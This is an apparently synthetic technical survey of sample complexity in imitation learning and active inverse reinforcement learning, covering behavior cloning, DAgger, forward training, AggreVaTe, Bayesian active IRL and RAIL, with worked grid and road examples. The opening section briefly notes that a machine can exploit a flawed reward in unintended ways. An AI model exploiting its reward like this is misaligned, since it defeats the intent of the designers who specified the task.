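# Sample complexity of active inverse reinforcement learning and interactive imitation

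## Imitation, inverse reinforcement learning and the ways of counting expert effort

In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from an expert who performs it. Engineers have used it to teach cars to steer and robot arms to grasp, and it also covers distillation, the training of a small language model to reproduce the output of a larger one. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, the machine tries actions and collects a numerical reward, which somebody must first define. Rewards are hard to design, and a machine can exploit a flawed one in ways its designer never intended. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists these problems among the reasons why it is sometimes easier, quicker or safer to demonstrate a task instead.

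A learner can use expert demonstrations to find a policy, a rule for acting, that does as well as the expert's. It can also use them to infer a reward function that explains why the expert acts that way, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Both take the expert's time. An offline learner works from a fixed set of demonstrations and cannot ask the expert for more. An interactive learner runs its own policy and can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, while an active learner chooses the states or environments where it will use the expert's effort. Sample complexity is the number of demonstrations, answers or trial steps that suffice for a stated accuracy, and comparing it with and without active selection shows how much choosing them this way saves.

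### A robot on nine squares

Theorists model the task as an episodic Markov decision process. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) define it in nearly the same way. The process has a set of states, a set of actions and a horizon H, which is the number of steps in an episode. At step h the learner is in state x_h, takes action a_h, earns the reward r_h(x_h, a_h) and moves to a new state x_{h+1} with probability P_h(x_{h+1} | x_h, a_h). The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

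As an example, a robot moves on a three-by-three grid numbered like a computer's numeric keypad, with 1, 2, 3 along the bottom and 7, 8, 9 on top. It starts in square 1. It can move up, down, left or right, or stay, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. A charging station in square 9 gives a reward of 1 for every step that the robot begins there. Square 5 is a pit that the robot cannot leave. An episode lasts H = 10 steps.

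A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. The expert's policy π_E moves the robot up to square 7, then right to square 9, and keeps it there. The robot spends its first four steps in squares 1, 4, 7 and 8 and the other six in square 9, so the expert's expected total reward, J(π_E), is 6. The value function V_h(x) is the reward still to come from state x at step h, and Q_h(x, a) is the same quantity when the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy. At step 2 in square 4, the expert's Q-values are 6 for "up", 5 for "stay", which wastes a step, and 0 for "right".

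Suboptimality is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, J(π_E) − J(π); other names for it are regret and imitation gap. Suppose a learner copies the expert except that in square 4 it turns right one time in ten. Its state distribution, the probability of being in each square at a given step, then differs from the expert's: at step 3 it puts 0.9 on square 7 and 0.1 on the pit. Its expected reward is 5.4 and its suboptimality 0.6. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, gives the same answer:

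J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_h E[ Q_h(x_h, π_E) − Q_h(x_h, π) ],

where Q is the expert's and Q_h(x, π) averages it over the actions that π takes. The average runs over the states that the learner reaches. Here only step 2 contributes, with 0.1 × 6. Fill in the pit and no single wrong move costs more than 2, provided the expert steers from then on; this worst cost of one mistake is the recoverability μ.

The numbers depend on the scale of the reward. Most papers use a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so an episode of H steps has a total reward of at most H. Foster and colleagues instead cap the total at R, which separates the effect of a long task from that of a large total reward.

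Behavior cloning, the simplest way to imitate, treats the expert's recorded actions as the right answers in an ordinary supervised-learning problem. A demonstration is a full episode that the expert performs, recorded as states and actions. One demonstration teaches the robot what to do in squares 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9 but not in squares 2, 3 and 6. If the robot strays into one of those three squares, it has no guidance, so its errors can compound.

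### Two rewards that explain the same route

The cloned robot does not know that the charger matters. IRL tries to find this out, and it meets a difficulty at once. Compare two rewards on the keypad grid:

- Reward A pays 1 on square 9 and nothing elsewhere.
- Reward B pays 1 on square 9, 0.1 on square 8 and nothing elsewhere.

The expert's route is optimal under both rewards, with a total of 6 under A and 6.1 under B, so more recordings of the same route cannot show which reward the expert has. A wall around square 9 would show it, because an expert with reward B would go to square 8 and stay there, while an expert with reward A would have no reason to go anywhere in particular.

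In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They used linear inequalities to characterize the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, now usually called the feasible reward set. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities because it makes any behavior optimal.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the causes of ambiguity about the expert's reward. A constant reward is consistent with any behavior. Multiplying a reward by a positive factor, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, changes no behavior in any environment, so they regard both as harmless differences in representation. The remaining ambiguity is between rewards that imply the same behavior in one environment but different behavior in another, and they show that a learner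 who can choose the environments can remove it.

A subtler transformation is called potential shaping. It assigns every square a number, its potential, and adds to the robot's reward for each move the potential of the square it enters minus that of the square it leaves. If the potential after the last step is zero, the additions along any route sum to a term that depends only on the start, so the ranking of routes doesn't change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on a 1999 proof that potential shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies. An expert who randomizes, choosing better actions more often but not always, reveals more about the reward. Even so, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that under such a model the expert's behavior in one environment determines the reward only up to potential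 shaping and changes in places the expert never visits.

A robot that only has to match the expert on the same grid can use either A or B, but the choice between them matters if the robot will use the reward on another grid. Recovering a reward therefore needs its own accuracy measures and bounds.

### Access to the environment and to the expert

Two theorems about imitation can disagree simply because their learners may do different things.

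| Form of access | What the learner may do | On the keypad grid |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Read recorded episodes | Reads the route 1, 4, 7, 8, 9 |
| Simulator access | Run its own episodes from the usual start | Drives from square 1 and sees where it lands |
| Expert resets | Also start practice in any state from the demonstrations | Starts in 8 and practises the last move |
| Generative model | Name any state and action and receive a sampled next state | Tries "right" in 4 and gets 5 |
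| Known dynamics | Look up every transition probability | Has the map, pit included |
| Labels on request | Ask for the expert's action in one state | Strays into 6, asks, and gets "up" |

The first five rows describe access to the environment, from weakest to strongest. Labels come from the expert and can be combined with any of the others. For instance, in the usual interactive protocol the learner has simulator access and gets labels along its own episodes, but does not see the rewards.

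These kinds of access rank differently by how hard they are to obtain in practice. Running episodes is easy in software, but exploration on a physical robot can be expensive or unsafe. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which speeds up IRL by using expert resets, says that most simulators allow such resets but that it is unclear how to perform them in the real world. Local access is a similar ability that lets the learner return to any state it has already visited. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that a programmer can provide it by saving simulator checkpoints, whereas a full generative model appears mainly in theory. A generative model also lets the learner query states that could never occur. Known dynamics can be a realistic assumption. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), Rajaraman,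 Yang and colleagues point to robots for which engineers have accurate models but no good summary of what the expert wants.

Expert labels are often the bottleneck. Each label uses GPU hours if the expert is a heavy simulation and tires the expert if it is a person, and some safety-critical settings forbid frequent interruptions. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists these problems and proposes sending the questions in a batch after each episode, leaving out states that resemble ones the expert has already labelled. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two other schemes. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot asks for help in states that look novel or risky, and in HG-DAgger, the person takes over on seeing the robot struggle.

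### Demonstrations, labels and steps

Expert effort and trial effort are measured in demonstrations, labels and environment steps, which have no fixed rate of conversion. With episodes of H = 10 steps, a behavior-cloning learner that reads 100 demonstrations uses 1,000 expert actions and no steps of its own. A learner that runs 100 episodes and has the expert label every state uses 1,000 labels and 1,000 steps. A third learner that runs 100 episodes and asks for one label in each uses 100 labels and 1,000 steps. All three use 100 episodes of data, but the third uses a tenth as many labels as the others if each demonstrated action counts as a label, and behavior cloning uses the fewest environment steps.

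This shows that the choice of unit can settle a comparison before anyone proves anything, though it doesn't show how good the resulting policies are. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that no interactive method improves on behavior cloning in general when expert effort is counted per episode, but that some do when it is counted per labelled state, provided mistakes are easy to recover from. The definition of a sample also varies. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a whole episode as one sample, while *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a single transition when the learner has a generative model, so that one episode equals H samples. The latter sets the mismatch aside because factors of H don't matter for its purposes, but in imitation learning the dispute is often entirely about a factor of H.

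IRL can also trade environment steps for demonstrations. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that IRL can learn from fewer demonstrations than behavior cloning but must repeatedly solve a computationally demanding reinforcement-learning problem. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an extreme example, a tree in which every step goes left or right and the expert always goes left. While it is still learning the reward, an IRL method can wrongly assign a reward to a random leaf, and the learner then has to search the tree for it. A tree of 20 steps has 1,048,576 leaves. Behavior cloning needs one demonstration here and no environment steps.

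An expert may take longer to label a strange state that the robot has reached by mistake than to perform the same action during a demonstration. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, experiments on simulated walking and running bodies favored interaction as long as a label didn't take much more effort than a demonstrated action. *ASkDAgger* (2025), which presents a method that mixes several kinds of human input, argues that time matters more than the amount of data for robots in the real world. If every kind of input is assumed to take equal effort, the method requires the most total effort during training of those compared, though it still generalizes better to unseen tasks.

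### What a bound asserts

Most guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the learner's class of functions contains the one it must learn. For behavior cloning, this means that the class of policies, Π, contains the expert's policy. In the nine-square example, there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 rules that assign one of five actions to each square, and the expert's is one of them. A rule that depends only on the column, and not on the time step, cannot match the expert, who goes up in squares 1 and 4 but right in square 7, all in the same column. Viano and colleagues instead assume that the learner can represent the expert's value function, which can be easier to satisfy.

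An upper bound is an amount of data that is enough for a particular algorithm on every problem that meets the assumptions. Because the data are random, the guarantee is usually that suboptimality is at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of an unlucky sample. Some papers bound the average suboptimality instead. The symbols O(·) and ≲ hide constant factors, and Õ(·) also hides logarithms. Reaching suboptimality ε takes about 1/ε demonstrations if suboptimality shrinks like 1/n in the number n of demonstrations, and about 1/ε² if it shrinks like 1/√n.

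Foster and colleagues quote a typical bound. With probability 1 − δ, the rate at which behavior cloning errs on the expert's own episodes after n demonstrations is at most a constant times log(|Π|/δ)/n. For the keypad class and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17.5, so the bound guarantees an error rate of 1% after about 1,750 demonstrations, up to the constant. Making δ a hundred times smaller raises that number by only about a quarter. On this grid one demonstration is enough, because nothing in it is random. The bound has to cover every environment, including much harder ones, and an upper bound does not show that a learner needs that much data.

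Under a minimax lower bound, every algorithm needs at least a certain amount of expert effort on some problem. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define minimax label complexity as the smallest number of label requests with which some algorithm can succeed even in the worst case. When the upper and lower bounds match, the minimax complexity is known for that unit of effort and those assumptions.

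Rajaraman and colleagues discuss a small environment that Ross and Bagnell built in 2010, in which a learner that makes occasional errors incurs a loss that grows with the square of the horizon. Behavior cloning loses nothing in this environment after a single demonstration. The example therefore limits what one can infer from an error rate, but not what a learner can achieve with a given amount of data.

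### Finding a threshold on a line

The standard example of how choosing questions can help comes from classification. Points on a line are negative to the left of an unknown threshold w and positive otherwise, and the learner must place its own threshold so that it misclassifies a new random point with probability at most ε. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows that a passive learner, which receives random points with their labels, needs about 1/ε of them. An active learner receives the same points without labels and sorts them. It then repeatedly asks for the label of the middle point and discards the half whose labels the answer determines, so it needs only about log(1/ε) labels.

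Suppose the target error ε is 0.001. The passive learner puts its threshold at the leftmost positive point it has seen. It fails if none of its m points fell in the stretch of probability 0.001 just to the right of w, which happens with probability 0.999^m. This is still 37% after 1,000 labels, and getting it below 5% takes 2,995. The active learner sorts the same 2,995 points and finds the boundary by binary search. The boundary can lie in 2,996 places, so 12 labels are enough, since 2¹² is 4,096. A learner that may ask about any point on a line of length 1, with points spread evenly, needs only 10, because ten halvings leave a gap of 1/1,024. *Activized Learning* (2011) reports that, in general, log₂(m) + 1 requests can replace m random labels on this problem. Active learning can also tolerate some wrong answers. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm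 that comes within a factor of log log(1/ε) of the optimum even when an adversary chooses the noise.

This gain can disappear when the task changes slightly, however. In Dasgupta's example, the positive points fill an interval instead of everything past a threshold. If the line is divided into 1,000 pieces of probability 0.001, and the positive interval is one of them or none, each negative answer rules out only one piece. The learner must then ask about roughly 500 pieces for an even chance of finding the right one. If the interval covers a tenth of the line, about ten random labels should find a positive point, and two binary searches of about ten labels each then find its ends. The saving therefore depends on which interval is correct. Hanneke and Yang add that, without noise, most hypothesis classes of interest behave like intervals in the worst case.

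Bisection works because one label determines the labels on half the line. When an expert's policy covers a finite set of unrelated states, knowing the right move in square 6 doesn't help predict the right move in square 2. For this reason alone, one would expect little benefit from choosing which states to ask about. Asking could still help in imitation because a robot's mistakes, unlike a classifier's, affect which squares it visits next, and a flawless expert's demonstrations may not include those squares.

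## 2010–2011: Compounding errors and training on the learner's own states

Guarantees for supervised learning assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its actions affect which states it sees next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon, and they proposed two algorithms that train partly on states the learner itself reaches. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), now a popular interactive method.

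### From a small error rate to a lost episode

Suppose the expert is deterministic and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let ε_h be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's in a state the expert visits at step h, and let ε be the average of ε_h over the episode. The learner can estimate ε by testing the clone on held-out demonstrations.

Now follow the clone until its first mistake. Up to that point it has copied every action, so its episode is one that the expert could have produced with the same probability. The chance that the first mistake comes at step h is therefore at most ε_h. In the worst case the clone earns nothing from then on and loses at most H − h + 1. Summing over the steps gives

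J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ Σ_h ε_h (H − h + 1) ≤ H Σ_h ε_h = εH².

A two-state chain shows how this happens. A car starts on a road. Driving straight keeps it there and earns 1, while swerving earns nothing and puts it in a ditch that no action leads out of. The expert always drives straight and earns 100 in an episode of H = 100 steps. The clone swerves with probability ε = 0.001 at each step on the road. It has a 9.5% chance of swerving at some point in the episode, and its expected loss is

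Σ_h 0.001 × 0.999^(h−1) × (101 − h) ≈ 4.9.

A classifier with the same error rate on 100 unrelated examples would make 0.1 mistakes on average. Doubling the episode length nearly quadruples the clone's loss, to 18.8.

The bound allows a loss of εH² = 10, and a clone reaches it by making all its mistakes early. If it swerves at the first step with probability 0.1 and never afterwards, its average error rate is still 0.001, but its expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Ross and Bagnell's example gives the same result. Measured in costs instead of rewards, the clone's total is (1 − εH) J(π_E) + εH², as if it incurred the maximum cost H with probability εH and the expert's cost otherwise. Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 result by Kääriäinen for a sequence predictor that trains on correct previous outputs but must use its own when tested. With the same error rate and length, his formula gives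 about 4.7 expected mistakes.

### Errors on the learner's own states

The clone's test score measures its errors in states the expert visits. The performance difference lemma, already used on the keypad grid, instead uses errors in states the learner visits. It writes the learner's suboptimality as a sum over steps. The term for step h is the average of Q_h(x_h, π_E) − Q_h(x_h, π), where Q_h is the expert's Q-function and x_h is drawn from the learner's state distribution. The proof uses a series of policies. The first follows the expert for the whole episode, the second follows the learner at step 1 and the expert afterwards, and so on until the last follows the learner at every step. Neighbouring policies differ at only one step h. Both reach that step with the learner's state distribution and follow the expert afterwards, so the difference between their expected rewards is the h-th term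 of the sum. Adding up these differences gives the total gap between expert and learner.

Each term is zero when the learner chooses the expert's action, and otherwise at most μ, the recoverability. If the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate ε on its own states, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ μHε.

Swapping the two policies in the proof gives another exact formula, with the expert's states and the learner's Q-values. This version fits behavior cloning, whose error rate is measured on the expert's states. But now the learner itself has to continue after each mistake and may lose all the remaining reward, which brings back the factor H².

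If the ditch has a ramp, reversing brings the car back to the road but earns nothing for that step. A swerve now loses at most 2, one for the swerve and one for reversing, so μ = 2. A learner that disagrees with the expert on 0.1% of its own steps loses at most 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2. No demonstration shows the expert reversing, so the clone may guess wrongly in the ditch and stay there. In that case it still loses 4.9, and its error rate on its own states is 4.9%, compared with the 0.1% measured on the demonstrations.

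Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give similar chain examples that differ in how easily a learner can recover from mistakes. Even when a single correct action repairs a mistake, a cloned policy can lose on the order of εH². If recovery takes k steps, an interactive learner's loss is on the order of kεH. If recovery is impossible, all the algorithms they consider can lose εH², since μ is then as large as H and the two bounds are equal.

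The size of μ depends on the task. When the aim is only to match the expert's actions, one mistake adds at most 1 to the total loss. Ross and colleagues note that μ is also small in environments where the expert soon returns to its usual distribution of states. For example, if the effect of a mistake shrinks by a tenth at each step, the mistake adds no more than about ten steps' worth of loss, however long the episode lasts.

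### Forward training: one policy for each step

To use this bound, a learner has to train on the states that its finished policy will visit, and it doesn't know these states until it has the policy. Forward training, one of the two algorithms from 2010, gets around this by working through the episode in order:

1. Sample starting states, ask the expert for the right action in each, and train a policy π_1 for step 1.
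2. Run π_1 from the start, ask for the expert's action in the states it reaches at step 2, and train π_2 on the answers.
3. At step h, run the finished policies π_1 to π_{h−1}, collect labels for the states they reach, and train π_h. Continue up to H.

Because the earlier policies no longer change, π_h is trained on the same distribution of states that it will encounter in use. Leaving aside sampling error, the average training error is therefore an error rate on the learner's own states, and the μHε bound applies.

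With 50 labels for each of 100 steps, forward training takes 5,000 labels and as many episodes, or about 250,000 environment steps if each episode stops at the state the expert labels. It also trains 100 policies, one per step, and the learner can't complete the task until the last one is trained. Ross and colleagues therefore considered the method impractical for most real problems, where H may be large or have no fixed value.

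The other 2010 algorithm, SMILe, gradually changes a single policy. The policy starts by always executing the expert's choice, and each round shifts a little probability to a newly trained policy. The guarantee of near-linear loss requires shifts on the order of 1/H² and on the order of H² log H rounds, or about 46,000 rounds before constants when H = 100. SMILe outputs a random mixture of policies, some worse than others, and Ross and colleagues warn that this mixture may be an unstable controller.

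### DAgger and no-regret learning

DAgger trains a single deterministic policy on everything the expert has labelled so far:

1. Let the expert perform the task and record its states and actions.
2. Train a policy on these data.
3. Run the policy, record every state it visits, and ask the expert for the right action in each.
4. Add these labelled states to the old data, and train a new policy on the whole set.
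5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for N rounds, and return the policy that does best in validation.

On the road with a ramp, the first policy may swerve into the ditch. The expert labels that state "reverse", and every later policy trains on that label. The designer can let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that better policies will never visit. The expert's share must shrink toward zero, for instance by halving each round.

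The analysis of DAgger rests on online learning, a repeated game. In round i the learner commits to a policy π_i, and only then sees a loss function ℓ_i that scores every policy in its class. In DAgger, ℓ_i(π) measures how far π disagrees with the expert on the states that π_i visited. The average regret after N rounds is

(1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π),

which compares the learner's choices with the best single policy in hindsight. (This differs from regret in the sense of suboptimality.) If the policies disagreed with the expert 3% of the time on average, and the best single policy would have disagreed 2% of the time on the same states, the average regret is one percentage point. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret goes to zero as N grows, whatever the sequence of losses. One such algorithm, under conditions on the loss, is follow-the-leader, which always picks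 the policy that would have done best in all previous rounds. Training on the whole dataset, as DAgger does, amounts to this rule.

Ross and colleagues use this to reduce imitation to online learning. Write ε_N for the loss of the best single policy in hindsight and γ_N for a bound on the average regret. Leaving aside rounds in which the expert takes some of the actions,

min_i ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

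Since ℓ_i(π_i) measures π_i on its own states, at least one of the N policies loses no more than μH(ε_N + γ_N) in reward. The training loss must be at least as large as the actual error rate, and DAgger also requires it to be strongly convex, meaning curved enough to have one clear minimum. Then γ_N shrinks roughly like 1/N, and about μH rounds reduce the lost reward to at most μHε_N plus a constant. Ross and colleagues note that this condition, though common, is stronger than those of earlier reductions, which needed only a good classifier.

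This count assumes unlimited data in each round. With a few episodes per round, the guarantee requires on the order of μ²H² log(1/δ) rounds. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 120,000 rounds for the road with the ramp and δ = 0.05, or 12 million labels even with one episode per round. Ross and colleagues expected that a finer analysis could reduce the dependence on H from quadratic to nearly linear.

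Ross and colleagues tested DAgger by training a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game from small images of the screen. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The cloned controller did not improve with more data, which they attribute to training laps that were too similar to show how to recover. DAgger's controller never fell off the track after 15 rounds, while SMILe's still fell about twice per lap after 20. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's best version covered an average of 3,030 units in stages about 4,250 units long.

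These results show that compounding errors can matter in practice, but they came from linear policies, which cannot always represent what the expert does. When Spencer and colleagues used neural networks and 25 demonstrations to clone experts on seven standard control tasks, the clones stayed within the expert's margin of error in nearly every case. On a simulated walker, the clone scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. The weakest result was on a four-legged body, with 3,353 against 4,186. Spencer and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding that robots face outside the laboratory.

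### Counting the cost of a mistake

DAgger's loss treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. In square 4 of the keypad grid, it does not distinguish staying put, which wastes a step and costs 1, from turning right, which leads into the pit and costs 6. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) introduced AggreVaTe, which takes the difference into account. The learner runs its policy up to a random step and tries some action, then the expert takes over until the end of the episode. The learner records the cost of the rest of the episode and trains its next policy to choose actions with low future cost. After N rounds, its loss is at most H times the sum of the average regret and ε_class, plus a term that vanishes as N grows. Here ε_class is the average extra cost per decision of the best policy in the class, so the bound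 needs no separate factor μ. However, the learner must observe costs, and the expert has to finish each episode instead of only naming an action. The method can also fail if the expert is much better than any policy the learner can represent. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert who takes a short road between two cliffs. The learner estimates a low cost for that road because the expert drives it safely, so it follows the road even if it can't stay on it and would do better on a longer, safer one.

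### What the bounds left open

The early results make interaction look better than behavior cloning by a factor of H/μ, but they compare upper bounds for particular algorithms. In these bounds, ε is the error rate on the expert's states for behavior cloning, while for the interactive methods it is the error rate on the learner's states. The bounds don't imply that the same number of labels gives the same ε in both cases. If behavior cloning reaches a lower ε with the same expert effort, that can offset its larger factor.

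The chain does not settle the matter either, because it assumes a clone that swerves. A learner that copies one demonstration exactly never leaves the road, and it also incurs no loss on Ross and Bagnell's example. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that the number of demonstrations does not appear in the 2010 reduction, which left unclear whether every algorithm must incur the factor H². In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, without knowledge of the dynamics, every algorithm must incur it in the worst case, even one that can query the expert. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reports that Rajaraman and others proved in 2021 that interaction helps when mistakes are recoverable. A 2024 analysis removed the quadratic term for behavior cloning under its own assumptions.

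The early work also did not aim to reduce the number of labels. DAgger requests a label for every state it visits, about 20,000 over twenty laps of the kart track. Spencer and colleagues add that labeling is hard for a person, who has to give quick steering commands to a vehicle that does not follow them. Many of the labels also repeat what the learner already knows. Once it has learned to drive straight, another 100 steps on the road add 100 more "straight" labels, while it would learn to reverse from a single label in the ditch.

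## 2009–2014: Choosing which states to ask about

Between 2009 and 2014, researchers looked for ways to query the expert only in states where the answer would be informative. They began with inverse reinforcement learning, where one well-chosen query can distinguish among many candidate rewards. They then turned to imitation learning and gave the first proofs that choosing which states to query can reduce the number of labels.

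### Asking where candidate rewards disagree

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a probability distribution over candidate rewards and update it after every expert action. They assume an expert who usually picks the best action but sometimes errs. In state x, an expert with reward r takes action a with probability

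P(a | x, r) = exp(η Q_r(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(η Q_r(x, b)),

where Q_r(x, a) is the value of taking a and then acting optimally for r. At η = 0 the expert acts at random, and a large η means almost no mistakes. Multiplying a reward's prior probability by P(a | x, r) for every recorded action, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the posterior, the learner's updated belief about each reward.

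The learner then asks about the state where this posterior leaves the expert's action most uncertain. Each candidate reward implies a policy, so the posterior also gives a distribution over how likely the expert is to take action a in state x. The learner divides the range from 0 to 1 into K intervals and computes μ_xa(k), the posterior probability that this likelihood falls in interval k. Its uncertainty about state x is the average entropy over the actions:

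U(x) = −(1/|A|) Σ_a Σ_k μ_xa(k) log μ_xa(k).

The learner requests a label in the state with the largest U(x), updates the posterior and repeats. The rule measures uncertainty about actions rather than about the reward because some properties of the reward, such as its scale, do not affect behavior.

In a small example from Lopes and colleagues, a robot stands on one of 21 positions from −1 to 1, spaced 0.1 apart, and can step left or right. The reward is −(x − 0.15)², so the expert always steps toward 0.15. A short initial demonstration covers the three positions at each end, from which the learner can infer that the peak lies in one of the 16 gaps between −0.8 and 0.8. If all gaps are equally likely and the expert makes no mistakes, half of the candidate gaps predict "right" at position 0 and half predict "left", an entropy of 1 bit. At −0.7, fifteen of the sixteen predict "right", and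 the entropy is only 0.34 bits. The learner asks where the entropy is highest, so it starts at 0, and the answer "right" leaves eight gaps. Questions at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 then find the gap containing the peak by bisection. In the published run, the learner estimated the posterior from 400 sampled rewards and also needed four questions, at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2.

Active selection saves more labels when each label reveals more about other states. On a 15-by-15 grid where the learner knew everything about the reward except the goal's position, active selection needed about a third as many labels as random selection to reach the same error. On a 10-by-10 grid where every square had its own independent reward, Lopes and colleagues found no apparent advantage over random selection, since the expert's move in one square revealed almost nothing about the others.

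The method requires known dynamics because the learner has to compute Q_r for every candidate reward. On a grid of 100 states, estimating the posterior required solving about 12,000 planning problems, one per candidate. Another version finds the most probable reward and samples only near it. This required solving about 70 planning problems, but it can miss probable rewards elsewhere. Lopes and colleagues gave no bound on the number of labels for either version.

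Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a bound for a related rule, which asks where the posterior's support for its favourite action is weakest. If the expert's policy is one of M candidates, the learner identifies it with probability 1 − δ after

(1/λ) log(M/δ)

labels, where λ is smaller for a less reliable expert. On the line of 21 positions, suppose that the expert steps the right way 90% of the time and that the learner cautiously assumes 80%. Then λ is about 0.094, and 64 labels suffice to find the right gap among all 20 with δ = 0.05. With a thousand times as many gaps, 138 labels suffice.

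The proof assumes that each candidate policy has a single best action in every state and that the learner overestimates the expert's error rate. It also needs a path between any two states along which, at each step, only one candidate policy changes its action. The line satisfies this condition because the expert moves differently at two neighbouring positions only if the peak lies between them. The condition fails if the candidate rewards are so varied that any policy could be optimal. In that case, Melo and Lopes expect active selection to bring a negligible improvement at best. Later Bayesian work, such as *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), also tries to select the most informative demonstrations.

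### Why an ordinary active learner is not enough

Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, searched directly for a policy instead of a reward. Their learner needs no model of the dynamics. It can run any policy in a simulator from the usual start, and it can ask a deterministic expert for the right action in any state. They wanted to reuse existing active-learning algorithms for classification, along with their guarantees.

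A passive classifier needs N_p(ε, δ) labels to reach error rate ε with probability 1 − δ, and a classifier that chooses which examples to have labelled needs N_a(ε, δ). For a threshold on a line, N_p grows like 1/ε and N_a like log(1/ε). The active classifier achieves the log(1/ε) rate only because it can draw unlimited unlabelled examples, which don't count towards N_a.

In imitation, the relevant unlabelled examples are the states that the expert visits. To reach them, the learner has to follow the expert from the start, which uses one label per step. Suppose the expert's decision at step 10 depends on a threshold, and the learner collects 2,995 unlabelled states at that step, the same number as in the earlier classification problem. Reaching step 10 takes nine expert actions each time, so the learner uses 26,955 labels before it can make the 12 queries of its binary search.

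Sampling states from an invented distribution, such as a uniform one, avoids this problem but leads to poor questions. For a moving bicycle, most combinations of angles and speeds are states in which nobody could prevent a fall. The expert's answers in those states are useless, and a person would soon tire of giving them.

### Active forward training

Forward training learns one policy for each time step and collects states by running the policies it has already learned. Judah and colleagues noticed that the learner can therefore generate as many unlabelled states as it needs in a simulator, without querying the expert. At each step, their method passes these states to an active classifier, which selects a few for the expert to label.

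If each policy errs at a rate of at most ε′ on its own states, the suboptimality is at most ε′H². The learner must therefore set ε′ = ε/H² to reach a suboptimality of ε. All H classifiers have to succeed, so each may fail with probability at most δ/H. Active forward training then needs

H · N_a(ε/H², δ/H)

labels, where the corresponding offline method needs H · N_p(ε/H², δ/H). If no single mistake costs more than μ, the bound from the previous section allows a looser target of ε/(μH).

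An active learner need not ask for more labels than a passive one if its classifier is chosen with care. One simple active classifier goes through the unlabelled examples in turn and asks for a label only if two rules that fit all previous labels disagree about the example. At worst it asks about every example, as a passive learner would. But the method inherits the practical drawbacks of forward training.

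### RAIL and its two lemmas

RAIL, short for Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning, produces a single policy for all steps. It begins with an arbitrary policy π_0 and repeats the following for H rounds:

1. Run the previous policy π_{t−1} in the simulator and collect states from all steps of its episodes.
2. Give these states to an active classifier, which asks the expert about some of them and returns a new policy π_t with an error rate of at most ε′ on this distribution.

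The states π_0 visits may be very different from the expert's, except at the first step, where every policy starts from the same distribution. Training on them therefore teaches π_1 the expert's first action. The states π_1 reaches at step 2 then resemble the expert's, so π_2 learns the first two actions, and so on. After H rounds the policy should match the expert for a whole episode.

Let A_t(π) be the probability that π agrees with all of the first t actions in an expert episode. If A_H(π) is at least 1 − κ, the suboptimality of π is at most κH, because episodes on which π and the expert agree throughout have the same probability and the same reward under both policies. The remaining episodes have total probability at most κ and each lose at most H in reward.

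The other lemma follows the agreement from one round to the next. If a new policy π′ disagrees with the expert at rate ε′ on the states that π visits, then

A_{t+1}(π′) ≥ A_t(π) − Hε′.

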